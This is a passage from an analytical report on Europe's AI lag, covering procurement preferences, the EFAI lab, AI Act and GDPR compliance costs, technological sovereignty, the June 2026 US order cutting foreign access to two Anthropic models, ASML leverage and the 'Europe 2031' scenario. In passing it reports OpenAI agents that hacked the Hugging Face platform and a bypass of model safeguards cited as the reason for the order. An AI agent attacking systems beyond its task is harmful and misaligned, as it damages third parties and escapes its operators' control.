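A large early order can do more for a start-up than a grant because it brings revenue, shows other buyers that the product works and helps investors value the company. Before the Dublin meeting, Macron was calling for a formal EU preference in public purchasing. According to Science|Business, he argued that China buys only Chinese technology and the United States prefers American technology, while Europe in practice prefers non-European suppliers.

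American experience gives this argument only limited support. Stanford HAI estimates that the United States spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, which is about 7 percent of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025 alone. Contracts can matter out of proportion to their size, particularly for defence start-ups, but the American AI industry as a whole grew mainly on private money.

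Preferring European suppliers also costs money. If a European system costs €12 million and an equally good American one costs €10 million, the buyer pays an extra €2 million. That might be worth paying for lower dependence or a stronger supplier in five years. It is harder to justify if the product is also worse, and a company with guaranteed public customers has less reason to improve. The extra cost can be large. The search engine Ecosia says it halved its costs when it left Mistral.

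Macron's answer is that companies should buy European when a competitive European product exists. But a competitive product should win many contracts without a preference. His proposal makes most sense where good suppliers lose for other reasons, for example because a tender demands ten years of accounts or because moving data away from the current supplier is expensive. Governments could fix much of this without requiring buyers to choose suppliers by nationality. They could split up large contracts, pay for trials and drop requirements that only big companies can meet.

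Governments also disagree about how far to favour European suppliers. Tech Policy Press described agreement between France and Germany on favouring European digital providers, but in February 2026 Macron's wider campaign for European products in chemicals, chips and technology put him at odds with the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, according to Bloomberg's *Macron on Collision Course With Germany Over ‘Buy European’* (2026). Germany exports a great deal, so it has more to lose if other countries respond in kind. A World Trade Organization agreement signed by the EU and the United States also limits such preferences, because it opens many of their public contracts to each other's companies.

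### The Paris meeting of 2 December

Private companies can also place large orders, and encouraging them to do so was one purpose of Macron and Jetten's meeting at the Élysée Palace on 2 December. The Dutch government's *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue* (2026), published three months earlier, had promised practical results such as investment commitments, projects that banks would finance and closer links between European buyers and suppliers.

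Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026) lists eight companies as the "Tech Creators": Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. Only Mistral is a young AI company. The others are large firms that could be useful partners for start-ups by buying from them, investing in them or taking them over, but they have different problems from the company in Lisbon. González's *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the large companies in Paris asked for faster bureaucracy and more money for technological infrastructure.

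The eight companies pledged to speed up AI development in Europe, and Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) puts the value of their projects at up to €150 billion a year. That figure is a maximum, and the pledge is hard to check. Signed orders from European start-ups would be better evidence of progress. The next day, Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported that Macron had again called for more public and private investment.

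The most concrete result was EFAI, the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland started it with the Commission. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will begin with more than €1 billion. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years. They include AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. The founders want it to do research that takes too long for venture capital and needs too much computing and engineering for universities.

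The participating countries also plan to give EFAI 100 million hours of processor time a year. That equals about 11,400 processors running day and night, three times as many as Mistral used to train Large 4. At an assumed price of €2 an hour, five years of this would be worth €1 billion. Private partners have promised €800 million, which is evidence that public support can attract companies. But once the computing time is included, they contribute less than one euro for every public one, while the signatories hope for private funding to be a multiple of public funding. EFAI won't replace the missing late-stage funding rounds, though it could give researchers a reason to stay and eventually produce new start-ups.

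### Aghion, Thornhill and Keynes

Philippe Aghion, who signed the letter, sees the investment gap as part of an old pattern. He told DW that Europe and the United States grew at a similar pace for decades until the Americans adopted computers and the internet more fully, and that Europe risks repeating the mistake with AI. He wants long-term research funding, more venture capital, more pension funds and a European version of ARPA, now called DARPA. Because he doubts all member states would agree, he suggests that France and Germany begin and let others join, much as seven governments have now done with EFAI.

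In the same interview, Aghion recommended that Europe develop specialised AI in fields such as health, where he considers its data much better than America's. He doesn't think Europe has to beat American companies at the kind of AI they already make. He also thinks some regulation could attract customers who want protection. The investment figures fit his case for specialised AI fairly well, since Europe's gap is far smaller outside generative AI.

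Thornhill agrees that Europe invents technologies and lets others profit from them, but he spreads the blame more widely. He writes that political leaders have been slow and had fully carried out only 60 of the 383 recommendations in Draghi's report by July. He also blames company bosses, fund managers and the people who run capital markets. In his view, American and Chinese capitalism is very good at directing huge sums to fast-moving technologies, even if this sometimes creates a bubble. He wants European capitalists to build their own "funding machine" and help close an annual gap of €800 billion, which is Draghi's estimate for the whole economy, including energy and defence, not just AI.

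Thornhill's diagnosis casts some doubt on the letter's third premise, that EU policy can change the causes of the lag, because the EU can allow pension funds to invest in start-ups but can't give their managers confidence in them. Common rules and a bigger market would make investment more likely, so policy can still help, though probably more slowly than the signatories hope.

Soumaya Keynes, another Financial Times columnist, is less worried about who builds the models. In Keynes (2026), *أين طفرة الذكاء الاصطناعي في أوروبا؟*, which also appeared in Al Bayan, she compares spending €800 billion over three years on a leading model to catch up with her own dream of becoming an Olympic runner while she jogs slowly round a park. She points out that Europe already earns money from the boom. Dutch machinery output was 43 percent higher in September than a year earlier, thanks to ASML, and EU exports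 of equipment for powering and cooling data centres are growing quickly. But she also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the building boom has added only about 0.1 percentage points to European growth.

Keynes also describes research showing that European executives tend to underestimate how much their peers spend on AI. When researchers told them how much foreign competitors were spending, they hardly reacted, but when they heard about competitors in their own country, they raised their own investment plans. Warnings about the United States and China may therefore do less to persuade European companies to invest than news of spending by domestic rivals.

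## Whether EU rules hold back European AI

The 54 signatories put regulation first among their five demands, writing that protecting citizens "cannot mean burying our innovators in bureaucracy". Their third premise is that EU policy can change the causes of the lag. For regulation, this holds only if EU rules slow European developers more than their American and Chinese rivals, and by enough to matter compared with the gaps in money and compute.

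### What the AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. According to the European Commission, the vast majority of AI systems in the EU, such as spam filters and AI in video games, face no new duties. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. It sets strict duties for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or helping decide who gets a loan. Providers of systems for these uses must assess and reduce risks, use good training data, keep logs and write detailed documentation. They must also make the systems accurate and secure, and let humans oversee them.

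Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties, whatever people use the models for. Since August 2025 they have had to document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of free open-weight models can skip most of the documentation. Makers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties could well apply to Mistral, Europe's largest developer, because the 3,800 processors it used for Large 4 would pass that threshold in about 11 weeks if they were as fast as H100s.

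The Digital Omnibus consists of two laws, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a page from the EESC, an EU advisory body. The AI law has been in force since 27 July 2026 and mostly changed dates. The data law, which the EU's institutions are still negotiating, would amend privacy law. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new date for AI in products and the deadline for marking content from older systems.

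| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices | February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | unchanged |
| AI Office's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | unchanged |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
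| Ban on "nudification" apps | none | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act overregulation and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That description is fair for the high-risk duties, which will take effect later in much the same form. But the new law also lets somewhat larger companies use simplified documentation, opens more supervised test environments and removes some overlap with the rules for machinery.

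The signatories want the Commission's Digital Fitness Check to end in binding cuts. The Commission opened this review in November 2025 to find out how its laws on AI, data, platforms and cybersecurity together affect a company that has to follow all of them. For example, a software company that suffers a cyberattack may have to report it to several authorities, on different forms and by different deadlines. The review can't fix this without new legislation, which is why the signatories want the cuts to be binding.

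The Commission keeps proposing laws. Pliauškaitė's *Notes from the IAPP Europe* lists a Digital Fairness Act against manipulative online design on 11 November and a Quantum Act on 25 November, although the latter is meant to support an industry rather than regulate it.

### Personal data and the Financial Times report of 10 November

Eight days before it reported on the letter, the Financial Times covered a different appeal, from 16 European business associations to members of the European Parliament. According to Prime, the associations, which include BusinessEurope and DIGITALEUROPE, argued that companies can't develop their own AI if the rules make data too hard to use. They warned that European AI would then be uncompetitive and Europe would have to keep relying on AI made elsewhere. Prime's headline attributes the warning to the newspaper, but it came from the associations. DIGITALEUROPE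 also represents large American companies, which would gain from easier access to data.

The dispute concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A company needs a legal basis to use personal data, and a developer that trains on billions of web pages can't ask everyone mentioned in them for consent. It can instead claim a "legitimate interest", but must then show that this outweighs the interests of the people concerned. Authorities in 27 countries may judge this differently. In September the Hungarian digital association IVSZ and a dozen other groups, mostly from central and eastern Europe, complained in IVSZ's *Getting the Digital Omnibus right* (2026) that small developers face "lengthy, costly, and uncertain assessments". They wanted a clear legal basis in a binding article, but the draft at the time mentioned it only in a recital, part of a law's explanatory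 preamble.

On 21 October, national governments agreed on their position, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that companies could train AI on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest, and that people could object. The privacy group noyb reads the text as far more permissive. Its *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026) argues that companies would no longer have to show that their interest prevails, because the law would assume it does for anything done "in the context of AI". It also reports that the legal basis is back in an article, so the business groups seem to have got what they most wanted from the governments. Parliament plans to settle its own position in February 2027.

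noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI provision, while Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Both can be true, because Germany's objections concerned cookie banners and the lack of a prior impact assessment.

noyb's founder, Max Schrems, calls the change a gift to American technology companies, which have collected Europeans' data for decades, while most EU companies have neither comparable data nor the capital to compete. Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, published by the campaign group LobbyControl, also blames a lobbying campaign by those companies and expects the result to harm Europe's digital independence. Yet European start-up associations want a workable legal basis too. The Portuguese and Danish ones, among others, signed FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026).

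Looser rules would probably help both start-ups and large companies such as Meta. A start-up would spend less on lawyers, while Meta could use the posts and photos of hundreds of millions of people. The start-up might therefore fall further behind Meta even if its own work became easier.

The GDPR burdens European developers more in one respect. A developer established in the EU must follow it for everyone's data, including Americans', while one based in the United States must follow it mainly for data about people in Europe. Total Telecom points out that the United States has no single comprehensive federal privacy law.

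### Copyright

EU copyright law lets companies copy publicly available works to analyse them, including for AI training, unless the owner has opted out. Developers have to find and respect millions of opt-outs, which owners express in different ways. The Commission has published a feasibility study on a single EU register of opt-outs. Such a register could make compliance cheaper without weakening authors' rights.

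The law is less settled for chatbots that look up news while answering. In November Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, concluded that this may infringe press publishers' rights, according to Pliauškaitė. The court doesn't have to follow his opinion, but if it does, a start-up with such a product may need licences, which large companies can afford more easily. Most of the money would go to publishers as payment for work that the chatbot might otherwise replace.

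### What compliance costs

Estimates of the cost of the high-risk duties vary widely. In 2021 the Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, for a total of between 5 and 9 percent of the system's value. Industry associations gave much higher figures in a joint letter published by DIGITALEUROPE (2026) in March 2026: about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, more than €200,000 for outside certification, and 10 to 20 percent of managers' time.

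Part of the difference depends on whether a company already has a quality-management system. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that setting one up from scratch costs €193,000 to €330,000, which is close to the figures industry reports. A company that already has one pays far less. None of these figures measures the effect of the high-risk duties, which don't apply yet.

Economists have measured the effects of the GDPR, because it has applied since 2018. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud provider to compare EU companies with similar American ones. After the GDPR, the EU companies cut their data storage by 26 percent and their data processing by 15 percent relative to the American ones. The paper calculates that a 20 percent increase in the cost of data would have had the same effect.

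*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law drove out about a third of them and that the number of new apps fell by half. The study shows that privacy rules can reduce innovation, but not that they put European developers at a disadvantage, since developers everywhere sell through that store.

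The cloud study is therefore the better evidence for the signatories. A 20 percent increase in the cost of data handicaps a company that trains models, but it is small compared with a 13.7-fold gap in private investment.

The Commission's savings estimate supports the same conclusion. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* reports that the whole simplification package could save companies up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Even if AI companies received all of it, that would be far less than the $265 billion gap between American and European private AI investment in 2025 alone. But the estimate doesn't count products that nobody builds because of the rules, which could be worth much more.

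### Late launches

American companies have launched several AI products later in Europe than in the United States. Meta released its assistant in the EU in March 2025, about a year and a half after releasing it in the United States. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after American ones and blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms.

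Such delays hurt European users and companies that want to build on the products. It is less clear that the delays hurt European developers, who face less competition at home until the products arrive. These two delays were unrelated to the AI Act's duties for model makers, which didn't apply until August 2025.

### Why rules can't explain most of the gap

The timing is strong evidence against blaming the AI Act. American companies attracted 5.6 times as much private AI investment as European ones in 2024, before any duties for model makers applied. The Act could still have had some effect, since the Commission published its draft in 2021 and investors can react to a law in advance. But Europe had already missed out on search engines, social networks and cloud computing before either the AI Act or the GDPR applied.

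American companies also have to follow the Act when they sell in Europe, since it covers anyone who places AI on the EU market, as the law firm Cooley explains. This makes competition more equal than the signatories' complaint suggests, but compliance can still be a heavier burden for smaller companies. If it costs €400,000, it takes 8 percent of the revenue of a company that earns €5 million and 0.008 percent of the revenue of one that earns €5 billion. Most of Europe's AI companies are small, and they usually make their first sales in Europe.

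Britain offers a rough comparison, because it has no equivalent of the AI Act but has kept most of the GDPR. Its AI companies attracted $5.9 billion in investment in 2025, or about $85 per inhabitant, compared with at most $33 in the EU and about $840 in the United States. The AI Act may explain some of Britain's lead over the EU, but London's financial markets and the presence of Google DeepMind are at least as plausible explanations. Even without such a law, Britain attracted only about a tenth as much per person as the United States.

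China has required public chatbots to pass security assessments since 2023 and controls what they may write about politics, yet its open-weight models are ahead of Mistral's. South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024 and still produced five notable models in 2025, though most of the law's requirements took effect only in 2026. These cases make it hard to believe that regulation is decisive, though they don't show that it is harmless.

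The AI Office's specialists put computing and electricity first. The evidence on costs and timing fits their ranking better than it fits the order of the signatories' demands.

### Three companies

The effect of the rules depends heavily on what a company makes.

| Company | AI Act duties now | Duties still to come | Main supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a frontier model | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary, risk tests, incident reports | None scheduled | AI Office |
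| Maker of software that reads hospital scans | Almost none | All high-risk duties from August 2028 | National authorities |
| Start-up with a chatbot built on a foreign model | Disclosure and marking of AI content | None, unless it enters a high-risk field | National authorities |

Frontier developers currently have the most duties under the AI Act, but they can also bear them most easily. If Mistral employed 30 compliance specialists at €100,000 each, it would spend €3 million a year, or a thousandth of what it raised in September. In 2025 it signed the voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, as did OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, while Meta refused. A month's delay may hurt a frontier developer more than the expense, because competitors keep releasing better models. Uncertainty about training data is probably a bigger problem for such a company than the AI Act, and a shortage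 of compute is probably bigger still.

The hospital-software company in Lisbon, which has raised €5 million, is in nearly the opposite position. On DIGITALEUROPE's figures, two years of compliance staff and one certification would cost it at least €400,000, or 8 percent of that funding. The founders would also lose up to a fifth of their time. The signatories' complaint is most convincing in this case, although a diagnostic product would need approval in the United States too, and already needs it under EU medical device law. The new duties overlap with that law, so combining the two procedures could save money without lowering the standard. The high-risk duties apply from December 2027 if the company's software sets the order in which doctors see emergency patients, but not if it only schedules appointments.

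A start-up that uses a foreign model has few duties under the AI Act, because the model's maker carries the heavier ones. The start-up must tell users they are talking to a machine and make sure AI-generated content is identifiable. It takes on a model maker's duties only if it changes the model substantially, which the Commission's guidelines generally take to mean using more than a third of the original training compute. But it becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it starts using the model to screen job applicants. It also depends on its supplier's willingness to launch in Europe, so rules for other companies can affect it more than the rules it must follow itself.

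### The missing authorities

Each member state must name at least two authorities (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). One, the notifying authority, approves the bodies that certify products, and the other checks systems on the market. The deadline was 2 August 2025. Fifteen months later, 16 member states had not formally named the authorities, according to a Politico report retold by 陈. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had chosen none, and the other ten had made only provisional decisions. Austria's opposition Greens complained in July that the government had spent a year arguing over who was responsible (Grüne, 2026).

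EU-level enforcement has begun with a small staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the Commission sent questions about safety, security and copyright to more than 30 companies on 1 September. In November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many had happened and how they affected the EU.

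In many countries nobody is ready to enforce most of the AI Act, which weakens the claim that it is already suffocating European companies. But the signatories could fairly complain that a start-up in Vienna that wants to know whether its product is high-risk has no national authority to ask. Careful companies may pay lawyers to prepare for an interpretation that turns out to be wrong. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying model. OpenAI can therefore deal with one office about ChatGPT, while a European start-up that uses OpenAI's model has to deal with national authorities.

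Supporters of the Act have as much reason to worry, because an unenforced law costs honest companies money, gives dishonest ones an advantage, and does little for the people it should protect. National governments could fix part of the problem without changing the Act, by hiring staff and making their decisions final.

### What people would lose

Postponing the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 leaves the public without some protections for 16 more months. If software rejects a job applicant during that period, the law will not yet require checks for biased training data or a human who can overrule the system. The postponement also delays the requirement that some users of high-risk AI, such as public bodies, assess its effect on people's rights before they start using it.

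The Commission's proposal could remove some of workers' existing rights under the data law. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data protection. Uber drivers, for instance, have defended their rights at work by using their right to see the data a company holds on them. The Commission made its proposal without a full impact assessment, so there is no official estimate of how much protection people would lose.

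The duties for model makers protect people who may never use the product. Without these duties, the Commission could still ask OpenAI about its agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face this summer, but OpenAI would be freer to refuse. Uuk reports that several civil society groups and researchers want the Commission to also verify what developers tell it. They argue that this would benefit European companies too.

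Robin Berjon makes a similar case for regulation in general in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, arguing that people and companies invest more in markets whose rules they can understand and rely on. This is plausible for hospitals and banks, which rarely buy software they can't trust. The argument is harder to apply to consumer chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people adopted before most of the rules existed.

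Simplifying the rules harms the public least when it removes duplicated work. In June DIGITALEUROPE (2026) and its partners asked for common deadlines and thresholds and a single place to report cyber incidents, and complained that the Omnibus didn't provide them. These changes would save companies time, and the authorities would still learn about every serious attack. Abolishing the duty to report would save companies more time, but the people whose data was stolen might never find out.

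## What technological sovereignty means and what dependence costs

The letter's second premise is that Europe will lose its technological sovereignty and competitiveness if it stays behind in AI. Dependence can lead to a sudden loss of access, as it did in June 2026 when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models.

Technological sovereignty means that no outsider can cut off essential technology or dictate terms. People often confuse it with self-sufficiency, which means making everything at home. A country that buys gas from six unrelated sellers and stores enough for a winter isn't self-sufficient, but no single seller can leave it without heat. European ownership doesn't guarantee sovereignty, because a French company that rents American servers goes offline if their owner stops renting them out. Keeping data in Europe reduces only some risks,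 because a company that runs the servers from abroad can still shut them down, or hand over the data if a foreign court orders it to.

After the Dublin meeting, Costa said that Europe could become "a leading and sovereign player in key areas" of AI, according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Put Investment and AI Value Chains at Center of Sovereignty* (2026). That is a more modest aim than self-sufficiency. The European Council's steering note for the meeting mentions Europe's reliance on foreign money as well as foreign technology, since investors from outside the EU often take on large, risky projects that European investors have yet to match. Chips, cloud services and capital differ greatly in how fast a supplier could withdraw them and how easily Europe could replace them.

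### Who could switch off what

| Case | Who could cut something off | What Europe would lose | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight model on European servers | The developer or the Chinese government | Future versions, but not the copy in use | No immediate effect; the copy falls behind over months |
| American-owned data centre in Germany | The owner, or the US government through the owner | Computing, access to stored data, American models | Hours |
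| French model trained on Nvidia chips | Nvidia or the US government | New chips, and later updates and repairs | Months to years |
| European firm funded mainly from abroad | The investors | The next funding round, and perhaps the firm's independence | Months |

The Chinese model leaves a European company less dependent than might be expected, because nobody in Beijing can take back the weights once the company has downloaded them. Users do inherit the developer's choices, such as which political questions the model avoids, and hidden flaws are hard to find. They can retrain the model to change some of this. Their main risk is that the developer may stop publishing new versions.

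The data centre in Germany does worst, although it is the only one of the four that is on European soil by definition. In June, Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke access to its models for "all users in all regions", including those served from Frankfurt, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. The US order concerned two models and left the servers running, but an order against a cloud service would reach Europe in the same way. American cloud companies sell "sovereign" versions of their services to address this worry. The Commission, quoted in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, believes these "do not address the core sovereignty issues", because foreign law still applies to the provider and the service could still be disrupted. Germany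 could take control of the building in an emergency, but it would struggle to run the machines without the owner's software and staff.

If the United States banned chip sales, Mistral could keep running Large 4 on the Nvidia chips it already has until they wear out, because a finished model is a file of numbers. The ban would hurt Mistral's next model. A near-precedent is the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) cites the rule as an earlier case of American controls affecting Europe, since it put much of eastern Europe in a lower tier than the west. But the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, so the rule is evidence that Washington was prepared to restrict access to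 chips in parts of Europe, but not that Europe was harmed.

Foreign investors have the least direct power. They can't turn off a model, and a minority shareholder can't dismiss the chief executive. They can refuse to invest in the next funding round, or sell the company if they hold enough votes, though European governments can block some takeovers. Ecosia's founder complained that Mistral isn't truly sovereign because it has international investors, but its dependence on foreign chips is a stronger reason to doubt its sovereignty.

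On this evidence, the signatories' wording is slightly off, because Europe has little sovereignty to lose in chips and cloud services. But it doesn't yet rely on foreign AI for anything vital, and it could lose that protection.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 mainly to vetted organisations, as DW reported. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it shut off both models for everyone.

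The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the official reason for the ban was that somebody had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and didn't justify such a broad response. Britain asked for an exemption, and American officials replied that there was "zero chance". The EU negotiated with the White House because Anthropic could not restore access on its own authority. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners".

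The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Mythos 5 returned first to selected American organisations, and international partners were due to follow, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

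### How strong the evidence is for each harm

The June order proves that Europe can suddenly lose access to an American model, but not that the loss does much harm. Anthropic's older models kept working, and AI Frontiers argued at the time that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable and that open-weight models were only months behind. The two models Europe lost had also been out for only three days, so hardly any European company could have built a product on them. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years could do more harm, but that hasn't happened yet.

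There is also good evidence that foreign legal control exists, at least as a power. American law allows US authorities to demand data from American companies even when the data sits on servers abroad. In June 2025 a senior Microsoft lawyer in France told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to the US government without French consent, though he added that this had never happened. A month earlier, the Associated Press had reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. The power has probably affected one prominent person, but that falls short of routine use. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) nevertheless described the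 June order as a step towards normalising such cut-offs.

Europe's delay in getting AI models for cybersecurity is well documented, but there is little evidence of its consequences. A model like Mythos can find flaws in software, so defenders who get it early can repair their systems before attackers find the same flaws. AI Frontiers reports that the EU obtained Mythos about two months after Anthropic first shared it with a small group of American organisations. The Next Web gives conflicting accounts of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describing it both as still in talks about access when the order came and as one of the users, along with NATO, that the order cut off. Neither outlet's coverage mentions an attack that succeeded because a European defender lacked the model. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was better off without these models, given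 their weak safeguards. Her argument is less convincing because keeping a model out of Europe does not keep it away from people who attack European systems from elsewhere.

Price rises are mostly a worry for the future. AI Frontiers notes that Anthropic tightened its limits on paying users at peak hours in March because it was short of computing capacity, but this affected customers everywhere, not just in Europe. As long as companies can change supplier twice in a year, as Ecosia did, no supplier can raise its prices very far. The danger grows if customers adapt so much of their work to one supplier that switching would cost more than paying its higher prices.

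Some profits certainly go abroad, but this is a poor measure of harm. Suppose a German manufacturer pays €10 million a year for an American model that saves it €30 million a year. Germany is €20 million better off after the fee. A German model that cost the same and worked equally well would be better still for Germany. But one that saved only €15 million would leave the country only €15 million better off, even if the whole fee stayed there. Profits can also go abroad without any cut-off or threat, so this harm is a matter of competitiveness rather than sovereignty.

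### ASML and the idea of leverage

A state can also protect itself by making others depend on it. This leverage doesn't remove the foreign supplier's ability to cut Europe off, but it gives the supplier's government a reason not to.

The Dutch company ASML is Europe's best example of a supplier that other countries depend on. Its most advanced chip-printing machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and no other company sells comparable machines. TSMC needs them to make Nvidia's best chips, and American AI developers need those chips. In principle, the Dutch government could slow American AI development by restricting exports of the machines.

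This leverage works slowly. If ASML stopped deliveries, TSMC would keep printing chips with the machines it has. Refusing spare parts and repairs would hurt sooner, but it would take weeks or months. Anthropic shut off its models in hours. Europe could lose American cloud services long before the United States noticed a shortage of chips.

Withholding ASML's machines would first hurt Taiwan, which has done nothing to Europe and makes chips that European buyers need. Using the threat even once would give every ASML customer a reason to fund a rival. ASML also depends on American customers and on the United States, where it makes the light source for its most advanced machines. The Dutch government, not the EU, decides on export licences, and so far most of the pressure has come from the United States. At Washington's urging, the Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China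 since 2019 and later restricted some older ones.

ASML is therefore more useful in a negotiation than in a fight. Dutch diplomats could, for instance, ask for guaranteed access to frontier models in return for cooperation on export controls. They would have more leverage if Germany negotiated alongside them, because the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's machines.

AI Frontiers suggests adding a second kind of leverage, computing capacity. Developers are so short of it that Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent machines from a competitor, xAI. A developer with much of its capacity in Europe would not want to lose it. But in June Anthropic was already on Europe's side, and it had to obey the order despite opposing it. Leverage over a company protects Europe only if the company can persuade its government, as Nvidia has sometimes done over its sales to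 China.

### The "Europe 2031" scenario

The best-known case for leverage, *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 11 June, one day before the American order. It tells the story of a fictional Commission official who can't get her superiors to take AI seriously. Its eight authors include AI researchers, think-tank staff, the investor Judith Dada and the journalist Tom Chivers. They call the 18,000-word piece "disciplined imagination, not a prediction".

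In the story, France and Germany propose in 2027 that critical public services use only European AI. Criminals then get hold of a powerful open-weight model, and the organisations that switched early end up paying ransoms because their defences are weaker. The United States and China respond by banning open-weight frontier models. In 2028 Washington makes the Dutch stop selling older ASML machines to China, and Europe gets nothing in return. A year later the United States rations frontier AI by country and puts most of Europe in the second tier. American companies buy struggling European carmakers in 2030 to build robots in their factories. By 2031 Washington is trying to take over ASML, and Europe must choose between American protection, dependence on China and isolation.

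Juijn and colleagues conclude that leverage "comes from being indispensable, not half-heartedly self-sufficient". They want tens of gigawatts of data centres in Europe, built partly with American companies in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier AI. They also recommend a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and more investment in robotics and industrial AI. Their other recommendations are Danish-style labour laws, which combine easier dismissal with generous support and retraining, and a hopeful account of what AI can do for voters.

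Daan Juijn of the Arq Foundation, a think tank, told Science|Business that Europe should assume it has lost the competition in large language models. He would still fund moonshots, ambitious projects with a small chance of success, such as LeCun's work on models of the physical world, but he wouldn't rely on them. Juijn also doubts that Europe's large market will protect it, because American companies with too little compute may choose to serve other customers first. If he is right, the EU would also find it harder to enforce the AI Act, because enforcement depends on those companies wanting to stay in the European market.

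A scenario like this is useful for showing how one problem could lead to another, and the order of 12 June made rationing models look much less fanciful. But the scenario is weak evidence about how likely the whole sequence is. If each of five steps had a 60 percent chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all five happening would be only about 8 percent. The authors were also unlikely to challenge each other's basic assumptions. In a newsletter post also titled *Europe 2031*, Dada recalls that after a few meetings they discovered they saw the world in much the same way.

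The critics mostly attack those assumptions. In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Kaltheuner shares the authors' urgency and their frustration with slow, indecisive EU policy, but she thinks they are betting on one view of where AI is going. She quotes the political scientist Henry Farrell, who refers to "hidden assumptions" behind the argument that Europe must join the American bandwagon.

Another reply, *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry*, objects to treating AI as a race. A race has a single ranking, so Europe's market, workforce and industry matter only if they put it in first place. The reply points to ASML, which becomes a liability by the end of the story even though the United States and China both need it. The criticism is fair, because although Washington could put enormous pressure on the Netherlands, taking over ASML by force would risk driving away the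 engineers and suppliers that make it valuable.

Following the advice about American data centres would give Europe more of the dependence that a foreign government can exploit fastest, in return for promises from companies. Anthropic's obligations to its European customers didn't stop the order in June. The US government itself would have to sign any guarantee, and even then a later president might ignore it.

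### Is it cheaper to depend on allies?

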